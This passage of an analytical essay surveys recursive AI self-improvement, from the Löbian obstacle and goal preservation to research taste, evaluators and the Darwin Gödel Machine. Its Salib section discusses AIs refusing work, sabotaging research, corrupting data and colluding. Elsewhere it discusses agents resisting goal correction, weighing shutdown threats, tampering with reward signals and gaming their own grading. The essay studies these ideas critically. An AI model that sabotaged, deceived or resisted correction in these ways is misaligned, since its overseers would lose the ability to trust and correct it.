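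The obstacle matters less for modest changes. An agent that only speeds up one of its subroutines may be able to prove that the new version gives the same outputs sooner, without having to prove that all its future conclusions are true.

Most proposed remedies give up certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% that a distant digit of π is a 7 before it has calculated that digit.

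The method treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the algorithm gives a statement a 30% probability, traders can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy and limited losses can make unlimited profits from it. If the prices didn't reflect some simple pattern, a trader who noticed could keep profiting from the mistake, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

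This algorithm also learns to give more weight to its future beliefs than to its present ones. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a statement a 95% probability, it would give it about 95% now. It avoids Löb's paradox because it only has to expect that its later self will usually be right, not prove that it will be.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the very long run. It can trust its later beliefs, but it makes no decisions, so it does not choose whether to build a successor.

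In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch proofs that certain agents that choose actions by expected utility would see no advantage in rewriting their own future decisions. Their most realistic result assumes that a self-modification changes only one future decision, and that the agent can judge how good its best future choice will be before knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They expect better versions of these results to remain "woefully unrealistic".

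Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself in this way, and offers two replacements that stay consistent.

None of this stops an agent willing to act on good evidence, as people do when they train a successor or have a child. Proof matters because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of ruining the agent's goals, the chance that the goals survive 100 rewrites is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The Löbian obstacle is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that a self-improving agent will stay safe, but it is weak evidence that such an agent is impossible.

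### Why an agent would keep its goals

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves unless their designers prevent it, because a more capable system is better at reaching its goal. He also argues that a system will tend to keep its goal, because a future version with a different goal would work towards something else.

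*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into theorems and finds that it holds for only some kinds of agent. Its example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, the agent can replace its goal with one that gives every situation the highest possible score.

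Suppose a win is worth 1 to the agent and a loss 0, and that each game counts for 90% as much as the one before. If the agent wins a share *w* of its games, the total is:

*w* + 0.9*w* + 0.9²*w* + … = *w* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*w*

The agent now wins half its games. A better method of searching for moves would raise its share to 70%. If it adopted the new goal, it would have no reason to play well and would lose every game. Whether it adopts the new goal depends on how it scores the options:

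| Option | Games won afterwards | Score by its present goal | Score by the goal it would then have | Score if it ignores the effects of changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Better search | 70% | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| New goal | 0% | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An agent that foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current goal will improve its search but refuse a new goal. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "realistic" and prove that, under their assumptions, any changes it makes leave its behaviour just as good by its original goal. An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), proved a similar result for agents that change themselves only for a definite gain.

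A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have then, so it accepts the new goal at once. An "ignorant" agent assumes that it will keep behaving as it does now, however it modifies itself. It therefore rates the options equally, so it could damage itself by accident and has no reason to install the better search. For goals to lead an agent to improve itself, the agent must also understand how a change would affect its later behaviour.

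Even a realistic agent may accept a new goal if someone else will respond to its choice. Suppose the chess agent's owner will switch it off unless it adopts the goal of entertaining its opponents, and that it would still win 30% of its games with that goal. Refusing scores 0 and accepting scores 3, so it accepts. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the environment can't respond to the agent's changes to itself.

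Keeping a goal is not always desirable either. If the designers specified the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem also doesn't rule out cheating. An agent whose goal is to receive the signal for a win might alter the chess program to send that signal after every game, without changing its goal.

An AI that protected its goals would show that it pursued them, but not that it endorsed them. The chess agent refuses the new goal because adopting it would mean winning fewer games, and it can do this without any opinion about whether winning at chess is worth wanting. Harry Frankfurt calls an agent that has no such opinions about its own desires a wanton.

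### Salib's case that AI would hold back

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what each change will do. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI without this knowledge would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI.

The familiar argument for that fear has three premises: a system can combine great ability with any goal, almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and nobody knows how to reliably give it the goal they intend. Salib accepts all three and applies them to an AI that makes paper clips and is considering building a better AI.

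If the first AI tells its successor to collect steel, the successor may take apart the first AI's hardware for the metal. Giving the successor a copy of the first AI's own goal may not help. If that goal is "maximise the paper clips that I make", "I" in the successor's copy refers to the successor, so the two AIs compete for the same metal.

Suppose the first AI avoids this by training the successor with the same reward, so that both gain from every paper clip. Their goals could still differ, because training doesn't always instil the goal it rewards. The first AI earned its rewards by bending metal into paper clips, and may have come to value bending metal for its own sake. A more capable successor might discover that casting paper clips is faster and come to value casting. It would then make more paper clips, but its goal would conflict with that of an AI that values bending.

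Salib supports this step with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys. The training environment always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key. An AI also can't easily copy its learned values, because they are spread across billions of weights that neither people nor the AI can interpret.

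Salib thinks an AI would first be able to see the danger in a successor, then to build one, and last to give it the right goal. He reasons that most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody yet knows how to give it the right goal. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

The economist Joshua Gans had made a related argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018). According to Salib, Gans assumed that an AI could improve itself only by building narrower systems that specialise in gaining power. Salib's argument is more general because it does not depend on that assumption.

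But the argument holds only if the danger outweighs the benefit. Suppose the chess agent wins 50% of its games and can build a successor. If the successor kept the goal of winning at chess, it would win 90% of its games. Otherwise, it would take over the agent's computers and win none. If *p* is the chance that the successor keeps the goal, it would win 90% × *p* of its games on average, so the agent should build it if *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%. If the agent won only 5% of its games, it should build the successor if *p* were above about 6%. An AI that is already doing well therefore has much more reason to hold back than one that is failing.

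Salib expects the AI to pause while it works on how to pass on its goal, which makes sense if the AI loses little by waiting. But if people are going to replace it next year, it may prefer a successor of its own design, which has at least some chance of sharing its goal.

### When companies make the decision

A developer doesn't need an AI's consent to train a better one, so the AI's reluctance makes little difference. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI beyond human ability on their own. He also calls it a serious danger that people might use narrow systems that lack self-awareness to improve AI. He sets those systems aside because his argument concerns AIs that act on their own goals, so it largely doesn't cover the second picture of self-improvement.

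To hold back progress, a reluctant AI would have to refuse the work or sabotage it. Salib suggests that several AIs might cooperate, perhaps by showing one another their code, and might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs or produce false results. This could slow a company down, but the company can compare several models on the same task and will tend to choose the one whose code works. Models that refused openly would lose the work to models that did not, and a saboteur would have to avoid detection for a long time.

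METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is also evidence against the idea that today's models are holding back. It suggests that we can learn little about how AI is improving now from Salib's prediction about AIs that control their own development. The estimate doesn't refute that prediction, because Anthropic's staff still set the goals.

### Upgrades that leave the goal alone

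An AI could also improve without replacing the part of itself that contains its goals, by running on faster chips, copying itself or writing better tools. Salib considers faster hardware relatively safe, but argues that an AI might have to do something as conspicuous as building a chip factory to get it. He adds that an AI running much faster might develop new priorities. Copies could compete if each one's goals referred to itself, and large groups can drift from what their members want, as companies and governments do.

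These risks are real, but they seem much smaller than the risk of training a new model. An agent can rent more servers without building a factory. Many goals also don't refer to the agent that has them. If ten copies of a coding agent all have the goal of making a website's export button work, one copy's success achieves the goal for all of them. And adding a useful tool to an agent's scaffold doesn't change its weights, so any goals stored there stay the same, although a badly written instruction could still change how the agent behaves.

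Readers of a shorter version of the paper suggested that an AI could change itself in small steps and undo them if its goals began to shift. Salib replied that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals and so would not want to undo the changes. This objection is good if the AI edits itself directly, but weaker if the old version keeps running and hands over control only after testing the new one. Even then, tests can miss a change of goal that shows up only in unusual situations.

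Salib's argument therefore applies mainly to retraining and to new models. An AI that avoided both would probably reach some limit, but it could still improve a good deal before then.

### AIs with nothing to protect

Salib's argument also assumes that the AI has a lasting goal that a successor could threaten. Today's agents mostly get their goals from their users. If a user asks a coding agent to help train a better model by Friday, a successor that starts work on Monday can't interfere with that task. The agent would have a reason to hold back only if it also had a goal that outlasted the task.

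Omohundro expects such aims to become clearer as systems improve. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess program that someone also wants to use for checkers. The program has to decide which game to play and how much each matters, and a utility function would settle this. But a user's instructions can settle it equally well, so the need to choose doesn't show that an agent will develop lasting preferences of its own.

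The larger models in *Utility Engineering* seemed to prefer keeping their current preferences. If they acted on that, they would have preferences to protect from a successor, but there is little evidence so far that they act on it.

In response to the claim that an AI without goals would go on improving, Salib argues that an AI must know it has goals to improve itself on purpose, because otherwise it would not know what to improve. He concludes that an AI able to do this could also see the danger. This is plausible for an agent that decides for itself what counts as better, but in a training pipeline the company can set that standard with a benchmark. A model can raise its successor's score on the benchmark without knowing whether it has any goals, so it could become good at improving AI before it saw any reason to stop.

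Salib allows for this order of events and thinks the AI would stop improving itself once it understood the risk. Self-improvement could then begin with systems that wanted nothing and produce one that wanted the process to end. Whether that system could end it would depend on how much control its developers had given it over their computers and research.

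## Whether recursive self-improvement still needs a breakthrough

A training pipeline can improve a series of models that have no desires, but people still do part of the work. The common view is that AI can't take over that part without a breakthrough. "Breakthrough" has at least three meanings here, and whether the claim is true may depend on which one is meant.

A breakthrough can mean a new scientific idea, such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. It can also mean an engineering capability that nobody has built, where people know what they want and have plausible methods but can't yet make them work well enough. Or it can mean a threshold that systems cross through many small gains, none of which looks like a breakthrough at the time.

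Suppose a research project takes 200 steps and fails if an agent gets any of them wrong. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 2%, of its projects. At 99% it will finish 13%, and at 99.9% it will finish 82%. Ordinary debugging might produce those gains in per-step accuracy, but anyone who counted only finished projects would see a useless system become useful.

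The difference matters for forecasting because nobody can schedule a new idea, whereas money and staff can often produce a missing capability, and systems will reach a threshold if the trend continues. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, distinguish *paradigm shifts*, such as a new architecture, which they consider nearly impossible to predict, from *evolutions* of present methods, such as longer memory. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that some companies see "the breakthrough approaching". "Breakthrough" here could mean a new idea, a missing capability, a threshold, or just the arrival of RSI itself.

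### The case that ordinary engineering is enough

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue in Anthropic's essay that "eureka" moments rarely advance AI. Ideas as large as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic's models are now good at this kind of work. In *Import AI 455*, Clark concludes that AI research mostly resembles building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas. He adds that it may not need them to automate its own development, but would progress more slowly without them.

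Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the last decade, largely through many small changes. Twenty-three changes that each make training 5% more efficient would together make it about three times as efficient (1.05<sup>23</sup> ≈ 3.07). An agent that can find one such change can look for the next in the same way.

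But the large ideas may still have been necessary. Many of the small changes refined the Transformer, and such refinements can run out. A more efficient model also isn't necessarily better at research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that agents which run whole research projects make their products more efficient but leave the efficiency of the research process unchanged.

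Favaro and Clark add that progress would keep compounding even if models never developed good research judgment, because people could concentrate on setting the direction and leave the rest to machines. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that they also cite, limits this. If people do a share *h* of the work at the old speed and machines do the rest *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is:

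1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

With *h* at 5%, machines that work 10 times faster speed up research about 7 times, and machines that work 1,000 times faster bring the speed-up to just under the limit of 20. So models without good judgment could make research much faster once, but the speed-up would keep growing only if people's share of the work kept shrinking.

### The case that something is missing

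AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts much of this. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he argued that models are becoming central to their own development and will automate both engineering and basic model research. But he expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive, because adding agents and compute also adds friction.

Some of the difficulties are organisational. A researcher can direct three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and agents built on similar models tend to find similar solutions. Companies also have to decide which projects get their computers. These problems would slow progress, but solving them doesn't require a new idea.

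Lambert's doubts about *hill climbing* are more relevant. Hill climbing means making small changes and keeping the ones that raise a score. Lambert worries that this won't produce the paradigm shifts he thinks new kinds of AI require. AutoML, which searched automatically for better network designs and settings, caused great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job.

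AutoML is a weak precedent, because a language model can write new code instead of searching through options that a person has set out. The general worry about hill climbing is more serious. It stops at any design that no small change improves, even if much better designs exist. A new architecture may do worse at first than an old one that people have refined for years, so a loop that keeps only immediate gains would reject it.

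Even so, this argument is about how far the process would go. Agents might improve the Transformer for years and stop when they had nothing left to refine. RSI would then have started without a breakthrough but would need one to continue.

Two well-known sceptics also mainly doubt the later stages. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns would prevent systems from rapidly moving beyond human comprehension and control. Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad's point that it is a strong assumption that growth could keep accelerating.

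Genewein and colleagues also describe a possible obstacle they call the *abstraction barrier*. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as they use now, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. The model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation. If so, today's models may be good at recombining human concepts but unable to form new ones, and training them on more text would not help.

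People before Newton lacked these concepts too. They acquired them through centuries of observation and argument, so the thought experiment may show only that a model needs contact with the world. That contact is unusually easy to provide in AI research, where an agent studying how networks learn can train thousands of small ones and look at the results. An agent studying gravity needs telescopes. The barrier therefore seems more serious for physics than for recursive self-improvement.

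### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether they saw a clear path to automating AI research. Those at leading AI companies mostly did, and expected incremental improvements to be enough. Academics more often named fundamental obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Exceptions included a professor who described the job as a huge search over the choices that go into training and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement.

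The interviews are better evidence of what the disagreement is about than of who is right. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found 10 of their 25 participants through contacts and recommendations. Company researchers have seen fast progress firsthand, but firm believers are also more likely to join those companies. The companies also have investors to impress. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one PhD student said raising such scenarios in academia risked ridicule. All 25 participants spoke before the models of 2026 existed.

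Interview participants and other writers suggest five things that may be missing. Participants named compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out. Other writers emphasize evaluation and learning after release.

| Component | What someone would have to build | Does full automation need it? |
|---|---|---|
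| Research taste | A model that picks worthwhile problems and drops dead ends | Yes, though perhaps not at the level of the best people |
| Independent evaluator | Tests that stay reliable when no person checks the results | Yes |
| Lasting learning | A model that gains skills after release and keeps its old ones | Probably not |
| Fresh data | Examples that teach more than existing human work does | Yes, but models can make some of it |
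| Compute and chips | More data centres, or methods that need fewer chips | Yes, but the amount mainly affects the pace |

A company that keeps people in charge can speed up without completing any of these, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests.

### Research taste

*Research taste* is judgment about which problems to pursue, which results to trust and when to give up an approach. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic tested a small part of it. Anthropic found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. It rated the model's choice better in 51% of cases for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Claude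 Mythos Preview in April 2026.

This is real improvement, but Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. In another 127 moments, when the person's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a quarter of a researcher's decisions were bad, a model with these scores would do better on 31% of all the decisions (0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20%). Choosing the next step is also much easier than choosing what to work on for a year. Salvaggio cites a trial in which agents handled the engineering but didn't abandon research approaches that had plainly failed.

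Favaro and Clark concede that AI might need a new idea, something like a replacement for the Transformer, to develop taste. They doubt that such an idea will be necessary, because every ability they can measure has kept improving, and models used to fail at explaining jokes but later learned to do it. Lambert instead expects research ability to level off, because there are too many things to try and too many ways to define success.

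Another possibility is that AI lacks good research taste but could acquire it through engineering, without a new idea. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that developers have plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates good taste. They could record researchers' screens as they work, or build practice environments that cover many kinds of AI research task.

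An automated laboratory needs some taste because it can't try everything, but it might need less than a human laboratory does. If agents can run small experiments for almost nothing, they can test ten poor ideas for every one that a person would test. This works only if small experiments predict the results of large ones, and if something can recognise a good result. Two of Field and colleagues' participants thought recognising good ideas was the bottleneck, since models can easily produce large numbers of ideas.

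Recent results in mathematics have weakened the objection that AI can't be original. When Clark wrote his newsletter, one of his main examples was a Gemini model that attempted about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians involved found interesting. Genewein and colleagues list much larger achievements, including a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. But a computer can check a proof, and there is no comparable way to check whether a research programme is worth pursuing.

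### An evaluator that does not depend on people

An improvement loop that aims to make code run faster can use a timer and a set of tests as its evaluator. No equivalent test exists for whether one AI model is better than another. Genewein and colleagues call this the *evaluation problem*. A solution would have to measure general ability in detail, be quick enough to use constantly, and keep working once models surpass the people who test them. They consider the problem unsolved and one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

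The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that models trained on their own output do well where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and get worse elsewhere. Models that reward themselves end up exploiting flaws in their own grading. For example, a model might give slightly higher marks to its more confident answers. Each round of training on those marks would make its answers more confident, and after ten rounds it might sound certain about everything without being any more accurate.

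Salvaggio compares a sealed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. He says agents with the same training lack the variety such a loop would need. He therefore also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, since something has to generate the signal that steers the improvement.

His argument works well against a model that learns only from its own evaluations. It's weaker against a loop that takes in outside results, such as whether a program ran or whether a newly trained network predicts unseen text better. The models improve in that case, whatever we count as the "self". Genewein and colleagues use "self" only to mean that a process feeds back into itself.

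Outside results solve only part of the problem. Lambert notes that a model can be more accurate on paper without being more productive for its users, and says the best researchers balance many measures. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that the key threshold was whether a model could evaluate and rank its own answers, which models had only recently begun to do. Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to help people judge, and splitting hard judgments into easier ones. These methods already exist in some form, so building the evaluator may be an engineering problem. But until somebody builds one, people's time will limit how fast the loop runs.

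### The argument from Gödel's theorem

One argument against recursive self-improvement would, if correct, rule out an independent evaluator. Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms can't prove its own consistency, and the argument extends his limits on proof to programs in general. According to the argument, a program can't improve itself because it can't prove that a rewritten version of itself is better.

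The last step doesn't follow, because a program doesn't have to wait for a proof as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. It could instead give its old and new versions the same *m* problems and compare the results. Let *d*<sub>*i*</sub> be the new version's score on problem *i* minus the old version's. The average gain *D* and its standard error, which measures how much *D* is likely to vary by chance, are:

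- *D* = (1/*m*) ∑ *d*<sub>*i*</sub>
- SE = √( ∑ (*d*<sub>*i*</sub> − *D*)² / (*m*(*m* − 1)) )

Suppose that, out of 400 problems, the new version solves 40 that the old one missed and misses 16 that the old one solved. The net gain is 24 problems, or 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the two versions were equally good, a gap this large would appear less than once in 500 tries. The test doesn't require either version to prove anything about itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a test of this kind to use on its own edits.

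A test is weaker than a proof. If a program tries 100 useless changes and accepts any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, it will accept about five of the changes. In their main experiments, Fan and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the model's chosen edit once on problems the model couldn't otherwise use. Tests also can't cover every situation in which the new version will run. But human researchers face the same limits and still improve their tools.

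Other mathematical results may limit how far programs can improve themselves. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) analyses the relevant limits on computation. For example, some problems get harder so quickly with size that extra computing power barely helps. Such limits would rule out RSI in practice only if they were close to what today's systems can do, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think they are.

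### Learning that lasts after release

Lambert lists continual learning among the new paradigms that hill climbing may not reach. Genewein and colleagues describe it as an evolution of current methods, and say a large research community is already working on it. They disagree about whether continual learning requires a new idea or only more engineering.

The main technical difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*. A network stores different skills in overlapping weights, so training it on something new can damage skills it already has. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) examines why forgetting continues even with the obvious remedy of limiting how the weights may change.

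*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that when a released model is updated, having to question its past evaluations is a bigger problem than the computing time. The benchmark reports, safety reviews and compatibility tests that a model accumulates all apply to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights puts them all in doubt. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same, although one of the eight steps in its argument is unresolved.

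In November 2026, Fan and colleagues reported that a model with 27 billion weights had made lasting changes to itself without further training. It examined its own failures, edited its weights and tested the results. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. That month, Daily Baltic's *AI model repairs weaker system by changing a fraction of its weights* (2026) described an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed about 0.016% of a much smaller model's weights. The smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose sixfold.

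Both results look more like repairs than learning. The smaller model already had the mathematical ability, but a fault in its network kept it from using it fully. The 27-billion-weight model sometimes got stuck, and on one problem it repeated a sentence 549 times until it ran out of room. After the edit, fewer of its answers ran out of room. Each session also started from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on one another. Neither experiment shows a model accumulating new skills.

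RSI probably doesn't need this ability. In Good's argument, each machine builds a successor, and a successor can learn during its own training. Agents can also pass on discoveries through files, tools and training data. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, which has recently made people more capable much faster than genetic change could. Lasting learning would still help, because a human researcher gets better over a long project, while a model with fixed weights must rely on its notes.

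### Data, compute and chips

Models are growing faster than the supply of new human text, and naively training models on their own output can make them worse. One remedy is to let a model think for longer or search through many attempts, then train the next model on the best results. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level in much this way, but it had an ideal evaluator because the rules of a game determine who has won.

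Forethought expects two further difficulties once AI matches people at AI research. The first is improving the data. Developers now do this by drawing on human experts and on software that people have built, but to go beyond the level of the best people, AI would have to make better examples from scratch. The second is a "paradigm tax" on new techniques. Models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about it. No such material would exist for a technique that AI had just invented, so models would at first be worse at using it.

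Forethought argues that these problems would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating, because they would lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose three stages would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress still speeds up. But if the slowdown grew as AI moved further from anything people had written about, so that the stages took 1.5, 2 and about 2.7 times as long, each would take 18 months. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on the slowdown staying roughly constant, and nobody has yet been able to measure whether it would. Forethought also accepts that a shortage of data could delay the point when AI first becomes able to do the research.

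Compute is a resource rather than an idea, and a shortage of chips could hold RSI back even if every other component were in place. Favaro and Clark say that progress might stall because chip factories, power grids or the connections between chips can't keep up. Genewein and colleagues add that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for large experiments to finish, and that building better chips takes physical work. Some new methods show their full benefit only in models trained with more compute. If much of past progress depended on such methods, better software alone might not keep progress accelerating.

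### Clark's forecast for 2028

Clark thought there was a better than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would be able to do AI research with no human involvement and could plausibly build its own successor. He didn't expect this in 2026. He thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, but probably not at the level of the leading models, which are far more expensive and take the work of many people.

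Most of his evidence is about engineering, such as writing code, reproducing papers and making training run faster. He concludes that AI can automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it isn't clear how much of the research it can do. His forecast therefore also requires either that AI research takes little more than engineering or that models will develop enough taste as they improve. The history of small efficiency gains gives some support to the first, and Anthropic's test of next steps gives weaker support to the second.

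Neither premise provides an evaluator. Clark himself warns that small errors in controlling models' behaviour add up over many generations. Small risks to an agent's goals add up in the same way over many rewrites, and the mistakes of an evaluator that occasionally preferred a worse model would too.

Clark co-founded Anthropic, which benefits when investors expect rapid progress, although he argues from public data and calls his conclusion reluctant. His figure looks somewhat high for the leading models because it leaves little time to build an evaluator that could replace people's judgment, but it doesn't rely on unknown science.

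A small-scale demonstration would be the first good test. If a small model trained a successor that was better at AI research, and the successor then did the same, that would show that present methods are enough to start recursive self-improvement. If each new model scored higher on benchmarks but was no better at research, a flawed evaluator would be the first explanation to check.

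## What today's self-modifying systems change and what they leave fixed

One published system comes fairly close to such a demonstration. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes A-Evolve-Training, which ran all the training after pretraining for a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. But people had chosen the objective and the range of changes it could try, and a good leaderboard score doesn't show that the new model could train a better one.

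Most self-modifying systems change something smaller than this, such as their scaffold or a set of training examples. The parts they can't change often limit how much they can improve.

### What systems improve and who checks the result

The survey sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves:

| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | An agent revises its answers or adds to its instruction file | 393 |
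| Trained policy | A model trains on solutions that it wrote itself | 340 |
| Evaluator | A model learns to judge answers more accurately | 318 |
| Research process | An agent proposes AI experiments and runs them | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. These counts partly reflect the survey's search topics, so they are only a rough guide to what researchers work on.

The survey also sorts systems by how closely people supervise them. In some, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic test approves each change, while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers describe systems in the middle group.

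Changing a system is much easier than improving it. The survey cites a benchmark called SkillsBench, which tests "skills", written procedures that an agent loads before a job. Skills written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models produced no measurable gain. Several later methods try to close this gap by testing and revising each skill.

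### Why open-ended improvement remains limited

The survey's central distinction is between *bounded self-refinement*, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and *open-ended recursive self-improvement (RSI)*, which also changes the criteria or method of improvement and has no fixed external standard.

A self-improvement loop can be recursive without being open-ended, because each version can be better than the last at writing the next one even if people chose the tests and never change them.

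One reason to doubt open-ended RSI is that a loop without outside information tends to get worse. The survey cites a finding by Shumailov and colleagues that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of what they learned. Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a fact appears in one in 1,000 of a model's training texts, and the model has exactly the same probability of including it in each text it writes. If the model writes 1,000 texts to train its successor, the probability that none of them contains the fact is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%, in which case the successor can't learn the fact or pass it on.

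Developers can avoid this by bringing in outside information, but the survey concludes that nobody has established how little is enough.

Its other main reason concerns the choice of objective. A loop can have an accurate evaluator and still work on a problem that no longer matters, such as making software faster for a chip that the company has stopped using. The loop's own scores would not reveal this. Models are also poor judges of which research is worth doing. The survey describes a test on 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, in which all twelve leading models were too optimistic about the proposals' soundness. Better models may judge research more accurately, but this weakness is a good reason for people to keep choosing the objectives for now.

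### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known practical self-improvement loop is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built to improve a coding agent. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine required a proof that a rewrite would be useful before making it, but the DGM makes the change and then tests it.

It begins with an archive that contains a single agent, made of a frozen language model and a scaffold with two tools. One tool runs commands and the other views and edits files. Each round then has five steps:

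1. The software picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent examines records of its own test runs and proposes a feature that might help.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising children go on to a total of 200.
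5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

A simplified version of the rule for picking a parent gives each agent a weight equal to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has three children gets a weight of 0.40 / 4, or 0.10. One that scores 30% and has none gets 0.30, so the software is three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. This protects the search from dead ends. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a loop that kept only immediate gains would have discarded them.

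After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, to replace exact pieces of text, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

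Zhang and colleagues ran two control experiments to find out which parts of the loop mattered. In the first, the original agent wrote every edit, so the agents in the archive could get better at coding but the editor could not. Progress was good at first but quickly tapered off. The full DGM went further, which is evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. The second control had no archive, and each agent built on the latest working version. A single bad edit then made later progress harder, and this version also did worse than the full DGM.

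The gains persisted when the researchers replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model inside the agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the new model, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

These results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced both. The first agent was deliberately simple, and the final one did about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people, so much of the 30-point gain probably came from rediscovering techniques that human engineers already used. It still matters that the loop found them without help. Each run took about two weeks and left the model's weights, the benchmark and the rules for managing the archive unchanged.

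### Successors that can edit the improvement procedure

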